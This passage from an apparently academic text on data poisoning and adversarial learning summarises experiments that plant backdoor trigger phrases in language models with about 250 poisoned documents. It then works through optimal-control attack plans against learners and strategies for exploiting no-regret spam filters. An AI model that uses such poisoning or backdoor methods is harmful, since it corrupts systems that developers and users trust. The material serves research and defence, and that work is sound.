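In Pawlick and Zhu's models, one person's noise matters less as the number of users grows. An experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute appears to contradict this. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in language models, a hidden response meant to make them produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared.

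The researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Larger models trained on proportionally more clean text, so the largest had over twenty times as much as the smallest. Anthropic reports that 100 poisoned documents did not reliably plant the backdoor, but 250 did at every model size. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data. Halving or doubling the clean data for the two smaller sizes made little difference to how many poisoned documents a model had to train on before the backdoor worked.

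Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a later stage of training on a smaller set of examples. Larger models may even be more vulnerable at that stage. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen and colleagues compared 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones learned harmful behaviour more quickly from small amounts of bad data.

However, the poisoned documents in the backdoor experiment all trained the model to give the same response to the same phrase, so their effects accumulated, whereas independent noise from many users tends to cancel out. The poisoned models also continued to write normally when the phrase was absent. The experiment therefore does not show that 250 documents can make a model worse in general, which is the effect that Pawlick and Zhu's accuracy term measures and that Poison Fountain's members want.

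Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as bypassing safety training, which earlier work had found harder to plant. The Independent quotes two Turing Institute researchers as saying that it would be relatively easy to create 250 poisoned Wikipedia articles. Anthropic considers getting such documents into a company's training data the main obstacle for attackers, whose documents must also survive later training and any filters. It argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, who can inspect the data and the trained model after the attacker has committed to a set of documents.

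### Which equilibrium does present practice resemble?

Present practice looks most like the status quo, in which most people hand over unaltered data and learners train on them. Pawlick and Zhu suggested in 2017 that the status quo seemed to match many users' preferences. But people might also behave this way because they do not know how much their data reveal or that obfuscation tools exist. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to measure how much users would pay for privacy, for accuracy and to avoid the trouble of obfuscating.

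There are also some signs that learners promise protection. Apple, for example, adds noise to some usage statistics on people's devices before collecting them. This matches what the learner does in that equilibrium, but it fits the model only if Apple would otherwise have faced widespread obfuscation. Nightshade's developers are openly trying to create such a threat, which would succeed if it led companies to change how they gather images.

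Under full obfuscation, people would alter so much data that learners could no longer train useful models. AI systems keep improving, which suggests that this has not happened, but it is unclear whether few people alter their data or filters catch most of the altered items. The missing measurements are the share of altered items in a real training set, the share of those that survive filtering, and how much accuracy a learner loses because of the altered items that remain.

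## How does a manipulator plan against a fixed learning rule?

When a learner always retrains by the same rule and the manipulator knows that rule, only the manipulator has anything to plan. The manipulator can use optimal control to find the sequence of alterations that does the intended damage with the least effort. Engineers use the same methods to plan a rocket's path or a chemical plant's operation.

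### Poisoning and evasion as control problems

In Zhu's control view of poisoning, the state is the learner's weights $w_t$, which the manipulator steers through the training items $u_t$. The manipulator balances two costs. The running cost $g_t$ is the effort spent at step $t$, such as the distance between the altered item and the clean one it replaces. The terminal cost $g_T$ measures how far the final weights fall short of the damage the manipulator wants. The problem is

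$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{T-1}}\; g_T(w_T)+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}g_t(w_t,u_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w_{t+1}=f(w_t,u_t).$$

For a learner that takes one step of gradient descent on each item, with step size $\eta$ and loss $\ell$, the update is $f(w_t,u_t)=w_t-\eta\nabla\ell(w_t,u_t)$.

The terminal cost can express different aims. A manipulator who wants the learner to end up with particular weights $w^*$ can use the distance $\lVert w_T-w^*\rVert$. One who only wants a certain future message to get through can set the cost to zero for all weights that let it through and to infinity for all others. The solution then leads the learner to the acceptable weights that take the least effort to reach.

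Evasion fits the same form with a single step. The model does not change, so the state is now the item to be classified.

| Part of the control problem | Poisoning | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| State | The learner's weights | The item that awaits a label |
| Control | Altered training data | The change to the item |
| Dynamics | The training update | Adding the change to the item |
| Running cost | Distance from the clean data | Size of the change |
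| Terminal cost | Distance of the final weights from the target | Infinite if the label stays the same, otherwise zero |
| Number of steps | One per update | One |

Suppose a linear filter gives two features weights of 3 and 4, and a message scores 10 points above the threshold. The smallest change that brings it down to the threshold lowers the features by 1.2 and 1.6. This reduces the score by 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 10, and the change has length 2. Control theory adds little here because there is only one step to plan. It becomes useful when earlier actions affect what later ones can achieve.

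The framework assumes that the total cost is the sum of the costs at each step, which Zhu lists as a limitation. Ten small alterations therefore have ten times the cost of one, even if an operator would overlook one but notice ten in a row.

### A worked example with two steps

Suppose a learner has a single weight $w$, which starts at 0. After each item $u$, it replaces $w$ with $0.5w+0.5u$. The clean items are all 0, so without manipulation the weight would stay at 0. The manipulator can alter two items, $u_0$ and $u_1$, and wants the weight to be close to 1 after the second. The total cost is

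$$(w_2-1)^2+0.1\,(u_0^2+u_1^2).$$

| Plan | $u_0$ | $u_1$ | Final weight | Cost of effort | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alter nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Look one step ahead, aiming for 1 each time | 1.429 | 0.918 | 0.816 | 0.288 | 0.322 |
| Alter only the second item | 0 | 1.429 | 0.714 | 0.204 | 0.286 |
| Optimal plan | 0.606 | 1.212 | 0.758 | 0.184 | 0.242 |

The manipulator who looks only one step ahead gets the weight closest to 1 but spends too much effort on the first item. Each update halves the influence of everything the learner learned earlier, so by the end the first item has an effect of only 0.25 per unit, compared with 0.5 for the second. The optimal plan therefore makes the second alteration twice as large as the first. The first item is still worth altering because effort grows with the square of each change, so two moderate changes take less effort than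 one large one.

With more steps, the effort would keep doubling towards the deadline, and the earliest alterations would hardly matter. Even if the manipulator could start arbitrarily early, the total cost would fall only from 0.242 to 0.231. The effort rises over time because the learner forgets. If the final weight were the plain average of the two items, both would have the same effect, and the best plan would set each to 0.833.

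### Dynamic programming and Pontryagin's principle

Dynamic programming, which the American mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, finds the optimal plan by working backwards from the deadline. Let $V_t(w)$ be the lowest cost the manipulator can still achieve when the weight is $w$ at step $t$. At the deadline this is just the terminal cost, and before it the Bellman equation holds:

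$$V_t(w)=\min_u\bigl[g_t(w,u)+V_{t+1}(f(w,u))\bigr].$$

In the example, the manipulator first asks what to do with the last item, whatever the weight happens to be by then. The answer is $u_1=(2-w)/1.4$, which leaves a remaining cost of $V_1(w)=(2-w)^2/14$. The first item moves the weight to $0.5u_0$, so it should minimise

$$0.1u_0^2+\frac{(2-0.5u_0)^2}{14},$$

which gives 0.606. The weight is then 0.303, and the rule for the last item gives 1.212.

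Pontryagin's maximum principle, named after the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin, takes another route. It attaches to each step a price $p_t$, called the costate, which is the amount by which a small increase in the weight at that step would raise the remaining cost. The prices run backwards from the deadline:

$$p_T=\nabla g_T(w_T),\qquad p_t=\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\bigl[g_t(w_t,u_t)+p_{t+1}\cdot f(w_t,u_t)\bigr].$$

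Each action must minimise $g_t(w_t,u)+p_{t+1}\cdot f(w_t,u)$, which is its own effort plus the next weights multiplied by the costate $p_{t+1}$. The costate is the derivative of the manipulator's remaining objective with respect to those weights. The word "maximum" comes from a version with the signs reversed. With discrete steps, the condition needs a convexity assumption, which the example satisfies. Here the costates are $p_2=2(w_2-1)=-0.485$ and $p_1=0.5p_2=-0.242$. They are negative because a higher weight helps the manipulator. The best action at each step is $u_t=-2.5p_{t+1}$, which again gives 0.606 and 1.212. The costate halves from step 2 back to step 1 because the learner forgets.

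Dynamic programming and Pontryagin's principle agree on the plan, but dynamic programming produces a rule that covers every possible weight, while Pontryagin's principle produces one sequence of actions from one starting point. *Maximum Principle Based Algorithms for Deep Learning* (2017) describes the latter as an open-loop solution, meaning that the actions do not depend on the state that actually occurs. Suppose the learner loses the first altered item, so the weight is still 0 when the second arrives. A manipulator following the fixed sequence sends 1.212 and has a loss of 0.302 from that point on, compared with 0.286 if it follows the dynamic programming rule and sends 1.429.

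Pontryagin's conditions are also only necessary, as the textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) stresses. Every optimal plan satisfies them, but a plan that satisfies them may not be optimal. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2024) ran into a related problem in *Data Selection via Optimal Control for Language Models*, where they used the principle for a benign purpose, choosing web text to train language models. Applied literally, the condition for the best selection puts all the weight on the single highest-scoring text in each round of the calculation. Training on one text is useless, so they shifted the weights only gradually towards the high-scoring texts.

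### When the manipulator cannot foresee the data

In the two-step example the manipulator knew that every clean item would be 0. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, dropped this kind of foresight. In their model, clean items arrive at random from a fixed distribution that the manipulator does not know. At each step the manipulator sees the learner's current weights and the new clean item $z$, and replaces it with an altered item $a$. The problem becomes one of stochastic control, where the aim is the lowest expected cost:

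$$V(w,z)=\min_a\bigl[g(w,z,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(f(w,a),z')\bigr].$$

Here $z'$ is the next clean item, and the discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later costs. With $\gamma=0.99$, a cost 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of the same cost now. The running cost $g$ combines the size of the alteration with the distance of the learner's weights from the manipulator's target, so that distance adds to the manipulator's total cost at every step, not just at a deadline.

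Zhang and colleagues solved the problem in two ways. In model predictive control, the manipulator draws a possible future from the items seen so far, plans the next $h$ alterations for it, carries out only the first and plans again. In deep reinforcement learning, one neural network learns to choose the alteration while another learns to estimate the costs that will follow. They trained these networks once, before the attack began.

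The experiments compared both methods with three baselines. The first left the data alone, and the second was greedy, minimising only the current step's cost. The third was clairvoyant: it used the whole future data stream, which no real manipulator could have in advance. Its performance served as a limit on what any method could achieve.

In a small test, the learner tracked the centres of two groups of numbers, which were really at −1 and +1. Its estimates started at −2 and +2, and the manipulator wanted to push them outwards to −3 and +3. These were the total discounted costs over 500 steps:

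| Method | Cost |
|---|---|
| No alteration | 3,643 |
| Greedy | 3,372 |
| Deep reinforcement learning | 1,267 |
| Model predictive control | 1,265 |
| Clairvoyant | 1,256 |

Both planning methods came within 1 per cent of the clairvoyant result. They made large alterations early, when the penalty for altering the data outweighed the immediate gain, and then needed only small ones to hold the estimates near the target. Effort rose over time in the two-step example, but it fell here because the manipulator was penalised at every step for estimates away from the target, so waiting would have added to the total penalty. Adding $(w_1-1)^2$ to the cost function in the two-step example makes effort fall there too, with best alterations of 1.553 and then 0.874.

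Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on ten tasks with real data, five classification and five clustering. Model predictive control matched the clairvoyant method on all seven tasks where it could plan 80 steps ahead. On the other three, the researchers limited it to 20 steps to save computing time, and reinforcement learning did better. The greedy method barely improved on leaving the data alone in any of the ten tasks.

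Their theory offers much weaker assurance than these results. Let $\varepsilon$ be the total difference in probability between the manipulator's estimate of the data and the true distribution, and let $C$ be the highest possible cost of one step. They prove that the wrong estimate raises the manipulator's cost by at most

$$\frac{\gamma C\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is $9{,}900\,C\varepsilon$. The total discounted cost cannot exceed $100\,C$, so the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.01. In the real-data tests, the manipulator had only 1,000 earlier items to learn from and still came close to the clairvoyant result on most tasks. The evidence that it can do so therefore comes from the experiments, in which the data source did not change and no learner had more than 60 weights.

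### How much does looking ahead matter?

*Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) found that a greedy manipulator can do almost as well as a clairvoyant one. The poor results of the greedy method described above suggest, by contrast, that a manipulator needs to plan far ahead. The two papers disagree mostly because they define "greedy" differently.

The learner in the clustering test moved its estimates by at most a hundredth of the distance to each new item. A manipulator who counts only the immediate effect of an alteration therefore sees almost no benefit from it, although the effect lasts for many steps. Margiotta and colleagues' greedy manipulator still looks only one step ahead, but it multiplies the damage at that step by a factor that accounts for the lasting effect. In their linear model, where each update moves the learner about a fiftieth of the way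 to the new data, the right factor is about 50.

Their model is simple enough to solve exactly when each update uses a large batch of data. The manipulator replaces each clean label with a mixture of the clean label and a target label, at a cost that grows with the square of the share given to the target. If $C$ is the price of altering labels, the learner eventually settles at a fraction

$$d=\frac{1}{1+C}$$

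of the way from the clean model to the manipulator's target. When the target is the clean model with all its answers reversed, the weights shrink as $d$ rises, reach zero at $d=½$ and then change sign. At a price of 1.1, they are still about 5 per cent of their clean values, which is enough to give every item the right label. At 0.9 they are about −5 per cent, and every label is wrong. Accuracy thus collapses from 100 per cent to zero at $C=1$, although the weights change smoothly. An operator who monitored only accuracy would get no warning before the collapse.

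Small batches help the greedy manipulator. At a price of 1, $d$ falls from 0.75 when the learner updates after every item to 0.55 with batches of ten and 0.5 with very large batches, because a single setting cannot suit every item in a batch. Clean data from a protected source hinder the manipulator. If it can reach only half of each large batch and does not adjust for this, $d$ falls to a third, which is safely on the correct side of the threshold.

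In experiments with images of handwritten digits and of cats and dogs, four kinds of classifier showed the same sharp drop in accuracy. In the two largest, only the last layer was still learning during the attack. The calculations also assume that the manipulator cares mainly about the long run, so they provide little information about an attack with a near deadline.

### Do real learners forget?

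The two-step schedule depends on the learner losing half of what it had learned at each update, and recent results on larger models are mixed. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, found that later clean training removed almost all the visible effect of earlier poison in language models, but that splitting a fixed amount of poison between stages could have a larger effect than concentrating it in one. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) derives that the influence of poison grows as a power of training time late in training, in a simplified model where the weights change little. In that model the poison stays in the data throughout, so its effects can accumulate, whereas Sanderson and colleagues studied what happens after the poisoning stops.

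How much a learner forgets is partly a design choice. In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) study learners that train on a series of tasks and are penalised for moving away from their previous weights. The learner in the two-step example is of this type and gives equal importance to the new item and the old weight. If it gave the old weight four times the importance of the new item, it would update to $0.8w+0.2u$, and the manipulator's best plan would bring the weight to only 0.40, at a cost of 0.60. Zhu had suggested, in general terms, defending a learner by limiting how far the manipulator can control it. However, this learner also adapts more slowly to genuine changes in the data. If the clean items switched from 0 to 1, the original learner would reach 0.75 after two updates and the slower one only 0.36.

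Hu and Duan prove that this conflict sometimes has no solution. If the manipulator can poison a fixed share of all tasks and shift their data in a chosen direction, then for some learning problems no penalty guarantees that the learner's error will converge to the lowest possible value. The shift looks like a genuine change in the data. Random noise without a shift can also prevent convergence if its size grows with the number of tasks. A guarantee is possible if the noise stays small, or if the manipulator poisons only a limited number of tasks however long training lasts. In the second case, the learner compares successive updates and rejects tasks that do not fit. Their defender takes the manipulator into account when choosing the penalty, so the problem is already a game in which both sides influence the model.

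### What limits the approach?

Dynamic programming needs a value for every possible state, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of weights. If each weight could take only ten values, a model with ten weights would have ten billion states, and modern networks have billions of weights. Margiotta and colleagues could not compute the clairvoyant attack even for a two-layer network, and their reinforcement learning program could observe only the weights of the network's output layer.

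Pontryagin's principle scales better because it follows a single path through the states, but that path is still an entire training run. Gu and colleagues reduced the computation by using a stand-in model of 160 million parameters. They followed its training for only 100 steps at a time, from five starting points, and used the results to train a small model that scored the rest of the text. The whole procedure took about a ninth of the computation needed to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Training on the selected text raised a one-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on nine tests from 49.3 to 51.0 per cent.

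The long horizon contributed only a small part of the benefit. In a separate comparison, accuracy was 43.2 per cent without selection, 44.6 per cent with a one-step horizon and 45.0 per cent with a 100-step horizon. This fits the finding that a well-tuned greedy method can do nearly as well as a planner. Gu and colleagues controlled the whole dataset and the training procedure, which an outside manipulator would not.

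A manipulator who does not know the learning rule cannot calculate the effect of altering the data. Reinforcement learning does not require a formula, and Zhang and colleagues present it as suitable for unknown learners. But in their experiments, the manipulator's networks trained on a simulation of the learner and had access to its weights at every step.

A manipulator can also look for an alteration that works against many learning rules at once. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) applies this approach to controllers, such as autopilots, that engineers design from recorded data. The manipulator alters the records without knowing the physical system or the engineer's design method. An attack counts as effective only if every controller the engineer might design from the altered records, within stated assumptions, would make the system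 unstable. The paper models the physical system as linear, which makes this requirement easier to analyse than it would be for a neural network.

The defender can also be the planner. In *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control* (2025), an attacker tries to learn from data how best to disrupt a linear system, and the defender corrupts those data so that the attacker learns a poor strategy that the defender has chosen in advance. The calculation again assumes that the attacker keeps learning by the same rule.

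This assumption is why the solution to a control problem is a best response and not an equilibrium. In the two-step example, suppose the learner starts to discard any item above 1 and leaves its weight unchanged for that step. A manipulator who follows the old plan loses the second alteration, since 1.212 is above the limit. The weight stops at 0.303 and the manipulator's cost rises from 0.242 to 0.669. A manipulator who knows about the new rule sends 0.769 and then exactly 1, which brings the weight to 0.692 at a cost of 0.254. Almost all the protection therefore came from the manipulator not knowing about the rule, so an operator has to test the limit against the new plan to measure how much it helps.

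## Can a planner exploit a classifier that learns without regret?

The learners in the control problems updated their weights by rules with no guarantee against a manipulator. An operator can get such a guarantee by choosing a no-regret algorithm, a rule for making repeated choices whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero, whatever data arrive. But it is still a fixed rule, so a manipulator who knows it can plan against it.

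### The Hedge algorithm

Suppose a spam filter has one detector for a message's text, one for its links and one for its sender, but can run only one of them in each round. After each round, the operator learns which detectors would have stopped that round's spam. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains why any deterministic rule for choosing a detector can fail, including running the one with the best record so far. A manipulator who can predict the choice sends spam that the chosen detector would miss and the other two would catch. The filter then stops nothing, although at least one detector would have stopped half the spam or more. A no-regret algorithm therefore has to randomise.

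Hedge, also known as multiplicative weights, is a standard algorithm of this kind. If $U_{i,t-1}$ is the total payoff that detector $i$ would have earned before round $t$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, Hedge runs detector $i$ with probability

$$p_{i,t}=\frac{e^{\eta U_{i,t-1}}}{\sum_j e^{\eta U_{j,t-1}}}.$$

Suppose that stopping the spam is worth 1 and missing it 0. With a learning rate of ln 2, or about 0.69, each success doubles a detector's weight. Three rounds might go as follows:

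| Round | Probability of text | Probability of links | Probability of sender | Detectors that would stop the spam | Chance of stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | Text and sender | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Text | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.29 | Links | 0.14 |

After the third round, the weights are 4, 2 and 2, so the probabilities for the next round are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. On average, the filter stops the spam in 1.21 of the three rounds. The text detector alone would have stopped it in 2, so the regret is 0.79.

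Over many rounds, a lower learning rate works better because it reacts less to chance runs. With $k$ actions, $T$ rounds and payoffs between 0 and $h$, a rate of about $\sqrt{(\ln k)/T}$ keeps the average regret per round below

$$2h\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{T}}.$$

For the three detectors, this bound is 0.21 over 100 rounds and 0.02 over 10,000. It holds for any sequence of messages. However, as with the lender's cutoff, ordinary regret does not account for how a different filter would have changed those messages.

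### What a planner can always secure

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that a planner in a repeated game against a no-regret learner can secure nearly its Stackelberg value per round. This value is what the planner would earn by committing first to the best mixed strategy.

In the attack-or-defend game, if the manipulator commits to attacking just under a quarter of the time, the operator's best response is to leave the defence off. The manipulator then gains 6 from each attack and averages almost 1.5 per round, compared with 0 at the Nash equilibrium.

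The manipulator can get this payoff from a no-regret learner without announcing anything. If it attacks at random in a fifth of the rounds, the operator loses an average of 2 per round with the defence off and 2.4 with it on. Each round of defence therefore adds 0.4 to the operator's regret. Because average regret shrinks to zero, the share of rounds with the defence on must also shrink to zero, and the manipulator's average payoff approaches 1.2. An attack rate closer to a quarter would eventually earn more, but it would make the operator's two options almost equally good, so the learner could take longer to settle on one.

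If $V$ is the Stackelberg value, the planner can secure a total of at least

$$(V-\varepsilon)\,T-o(T)$$

for any $\varepsilon$ above zero, where $o(T)$ stands for an amount that becomes negligible relative to $T$ as the game gets longer. The proof assumes that none of the learner's actions is redundant, in the sense that some mixture of the others always does at least as well. An operator who adopts a no-regret algorithm thus lets the manipulator lead. This fits the finding by Zrnic and colleagues that the side that changes its strategy less often becomes the leader.

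### How a planner can earn more than that

Some no-regret algorithms allow the planner to do even better. Deng and colleagues consider mean-based algorithms, which rarely choose an action whose total payoff is far below another's. Over $T$ rounds, an algorithm is $\gamma$-mean-based if it chooses an action with probability at most $\gamma$ whenever that action's total payoff is more than $\gamma T$ below another's. It is mean-based if $\gamma$ can shrink to zero as $T$ grows. Hedge is mean-based. With 10,000 rounds and a learning rate of 0.01, an action 1,000 points behind has at most $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005, times the leading action's probability.

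In Deng and colleagues' example game, the planner has two actions and the learner has three. Each cell gives the planner's payoff first. The 0.1 stands for a small positive number that they shrink as the game gets longer.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The planner earns 2 when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. But if the planner commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the planner loses 2. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, it earns at most 0 on average, whatever the learner's response. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

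Now suppose the planner plays Top for 5,000 rounds and then Bottom for 5,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the learner always choose the action with the highest total so far.

| Rounds | Planner | Learner | Totals for Left, Middle and Right at the end | Planner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5,000 | Top | Left | 500, −5,000, 0 | 0 |
| 5,001 to 5,500 | Bottom | Left | 0, −4,500, 0 | 0 |
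| 5,501 to 10,000 | Bottom | Right | −4,500, 0, 0 | 9,000 |

The planner averages 0.9 per round. The same plan averages about 0.73 against Hedge with a learning rate of 0.01, which shifts its probabilities gradually. The average approaches 1 as the game gets longer and 0.1 is replaced by smaller numbers.

The planner gains nothing in the first half, but gives Middle such a bad record that the learner avoids it for the whole second half, when Middle would be the right choice. In a spam filter, Middle would be a detector that does badly on the early messages but would catch the later ones.

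The learner's regret at the end is zero. It earned 500 in the first half, lost 500 before switching to Right and then earned nothing, so its total was 0, and no single action would have earned more. *Mean-based algorithms* (2026) makes the general point that a learner can be exploitable without high regret. An operator who monitored only regret would therefore not notice the manipulation.

### Why swap regret stops the plan

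Swap regret is a stricter measure that does detect it. Instead of comparing the learner's choices with one fixed action, it asks how much the learner could have gained by consistently replacing each action with another, such as playing Middle every time it played Right. If $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the actions of the planner and the learner in round $t$, and $u_L$ is the learner's payoff, swap regret is

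$$\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[u_L(a_t,\pi(b_t))-u_L(a_t,b_t)\bigr],$$

where $\pi$ can be any rule for replacing actions. In the example, the learner played Right in 4,500 rounds, all of them against Bottom. Middle would have earned 1 in each, so the swap regret is 4,500.

Deng and colleagues prove that a planner cannot average more than its Stackelberg value against a learner whose average swap regret shrinks to zero. Over the rounds in which the learner plays Right, the planner plays some mixture of Top and Bottom. If the learner has almost no swap regret, Right must be close to a best response to that mixture. The planner could then have earned about the same by committing to the mixture, so its average over those rounds cannot exceed the Stackelberg value by more than a negligible amount. The same is true of the rounds in which the learner plays any other action.

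Ordinary no-regret algorithms are enough in two cases. The first is when the learner has only two actions. The only replacement rule that regret doesn't already cover is then to exchange them, and the gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from always playing one and always playing the other. A no-regret algorithm ensures that neither gain is large, so their sum can't be large either. An operator who chooses between two detectors therefore gets the protection from Hedge. The second case is a game in which the two payoffs always add up to the same number, such as a zero-sum game. Every extra point for the planner is then a point lost by the learner, so the learner's regret bound limits the planner's gain.

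Limiting the planner doesn't always help the learner much. In the three-action game, a planner held to its Stackelberg value could mix Top and Bottom equally, leaving the learner with an average payoff of 0, the same as under exploitation. If the planner always played Top, the learner would earn 0.1 per round.

### The best plan as a control problem

A mean-based learner's next choice depends almost entirely on the total payoff that each of its actions would have earned. Deng and colleagues use this to turn the planner's task into an optimal control problem. The totals are the state, and the planner's actions move it. If the planner plays a mixed strategy $\alpha$ for a share $\tau$ of the rounds, the state $P$ moves to

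$$P+\tau\,\bigl(u_L(\alpha,b_1),\dots,u_L(\alpha,b_N)\bigr),$$

where $b_1$ to $b_N$ are the learner's actions and the totals are divided by $T$. The space of possible states splits into $N$ regions, one for each action that could have the highest total, and the learner plays that action as long as the state stays in its region. The planner looks for the path with the highest average payoff. In the example, the path starts at (0, 0, 0), moves to (0.05, −0.5, 0) while the planner plays Top, and then passes through (0, −0.45, 0) to (−0.45, 0, 0) while it plays Bottom.

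Mean-based learners are vulnerable to this kind of planning because they weigh old payoffs as heavily as new ones. If a learner has come to favor an action over thousands of rounds, it can take thousands more to switch, and during that time the planner can play actions that would otherwise draw a different response. The planner therefore benefits from accepting low payoffs early if doing so moves the state to a region where later payoffs are high.

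Only the differences between totals matter, which removes one dimension from the problem. The planner also loses nothing by replacing several steps within a region with a single mixed strategy, so the path only has to change direction at the boundaries between regions. Deng and colleagues conjecture that the best path either has at most $N$ steps or repeats a loop of at most $N$ steps, perhaps on a growing scale. They left open how to compute it and whether a general method exists.

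Guo and Mu (2023), in *The Optimal Strategy Against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games*, found the exact solution for zero-sum games in which each side has two actions. The state is then a single number. Using the Bellman equation, they proved that if neither side has an action that is always best and the payoffs are rational numbers, the optimal plan repeats a short cycle until just before the end. One of their examples has these payoffs for the planner:

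| | Planner plays L | Planner plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Learner plays U | 1 | 0 |
| Learner plays D | −1 | 3 |

At the Nash equilibrium, the planner earns 0.6 per round. Over 700 rounds against Hedge, the optimal plan repeats L, R, L, R, L and earns the planner about 0.667 per round. Playing L earns almost nothing, but it makes the learner a little more likely to choose D, against which R earns 3. The expected payoffs over one cycle are 0, 1.63, 0.04, 1.57 and 0.09. A planner who chose the best response in each round would also settle into a cycle, but would average only 0.642.

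The advantage shrinks in longer games because Hedge then uses a lower learning rate. Over 10,000 rounds, the same cycle would average about 0.618. This limit applies to every no-regret learner in a zero-sum game, whereas the planner's advantage in the three-action game does not shrink.

### Does the difficulty of planning protect the classifier?

For general games, finding the best plan is computationally hard. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, prove this for a planner who knows both sides' payoffs and faces Hedge with a known learning rate of $1/T^{1-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is a constant above 0 and at most 1. The planner must choose one action for each of the $T$ rounds. The number of actions on each side can grow as slowly as any fixed positive power of $T$. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt,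 no algorithm with a running time polynomial in $T$ can guarantee a total payoff of at least

$$R^*-cT+o(T)$$

in every such game. Here $R^*$ is the total from the best sequence of actions and $c$ is a positive constant, so the shortfall per round does not disappear as the game gets longer.

The proof constructs games in which a good plan corresponds to a good route in the travelling salesman problem, the problem of finding the best tour through a set of cities. Each of the planner's actions represents a road. The planner repeats an action until the learner has adapted to it, then earns a reward by switching to an action whose road starts where the last one ended. Extra actions available to the learner make it unprofitable for the planner to visit the same city too often.

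*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends the result to a wide class of mean-based learners and to planners who may randomise. It also proves that zero-sum games are easy. A planner who chooses the best response to the learner's current probabilities in every round comes within the learner's regret bound of the optimum.

These results give an operator little practical protection, because they concern the worst case among games with many actions. When the planner has few actions, it can find the best plan against Hedge by dynamic programming, since Hedge's probabilities depend only on how many times the planner has used each action. With three actions and 1,000 rounds, there are about 168 million combinations of counts, which an ordinary computer can handle. Assos and colleagues also list efficient methods for particular kinds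 of game, including some auctions and contracts.

A manipulator doesn't need the best plan either. In the three-action game, a single switch from Top to Bottom was enough to beat the Stackelberg value. The main step in Assos and colleagues' proof rules out only an efficient planner that guarantees more than 1,069/1,070 of the optimal total, so one that always achieved 99.9 per cent would not contradict it. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis start from a problem with a much wider gap between good and bad solutions, but their theorem doesn't specify the size of the loss.

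A lack of information may be a bigger obstacle. In another of Guo and Mu's games, one action always gives the planner a higher payoff in the current round, and the best plan is to play it every time. If one payoff changes from 1 to 1.9, the planner does better by playing something else in some rounds. A manipulator who has to estimate the operator's payoffs could easily choose the wrong plan. Keeping the algorithm secret is a less reliable defense than keeping the payoffs secret, because Deng and colleagues' two-stage plan works against any mean-based learner.

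### Which guarantee should the operator ask for?

Applying these results to real classifiers is an extrapolation. The theorems concern games with a fixed list of actions and the same payoffs in every round, and none of these papers tests its plans on a working classifier. The operator of a spam filter may never learn about the spam that got through, and one manipulator usually controls only part of the incoming mail. Retraining a neural network also involves adjusting millions of weights rather than choosing from a list. The theorems apply most closely to an operator who repeatedly chooses among a few existing detectors.

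In theory, that operator should use an algorithm with no swap regret if there are three or more detectors and the game isn't zero-sum. According to *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026), earlier work has shown that low swap regret is, in a precise sense, also necessary for this protection.

In 2005, Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour published a method that converts any no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret. It runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each action, and each copy learns what the learner should have played in the rounds when the learner chose that action. Combining the copies requires solving a system of $k$ linear equations in every round, which is quick when there are only a few detectors.

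The larger cost is slower learning, because each copy learns from only part of the experience. If the rounds divide evenly among $k$ copies of Hedge, the bounds on their regret add up to

$$k\cdot 2h\sqrt{\frac{T}{k}\ln k}=2h\sqrt{kT\ln k},$$

which is $\sqrt k$ times the bound for a single copy. The operator therefore needs $k$ times as many rounds for the same guarantee. With three detectors and 10,000 rounds, the bound on average regret rises from 0.02 to 0.04. With 100 detectors, it rises from 0.04 to 0.43, and bringing it back down would take a million rounds. An operator with many detectors may do better to shorten the list first.

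The guarantee also fails if the learner has a limited budget, such as a fixed number of messages that staff can review each month. The learner must decide in each round whether to use some of its budget or save it, and a manipulator can make either choice turn out badly. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* reports that no learner with a budget can guarantee even low ordinary regret against every sequence of actions.

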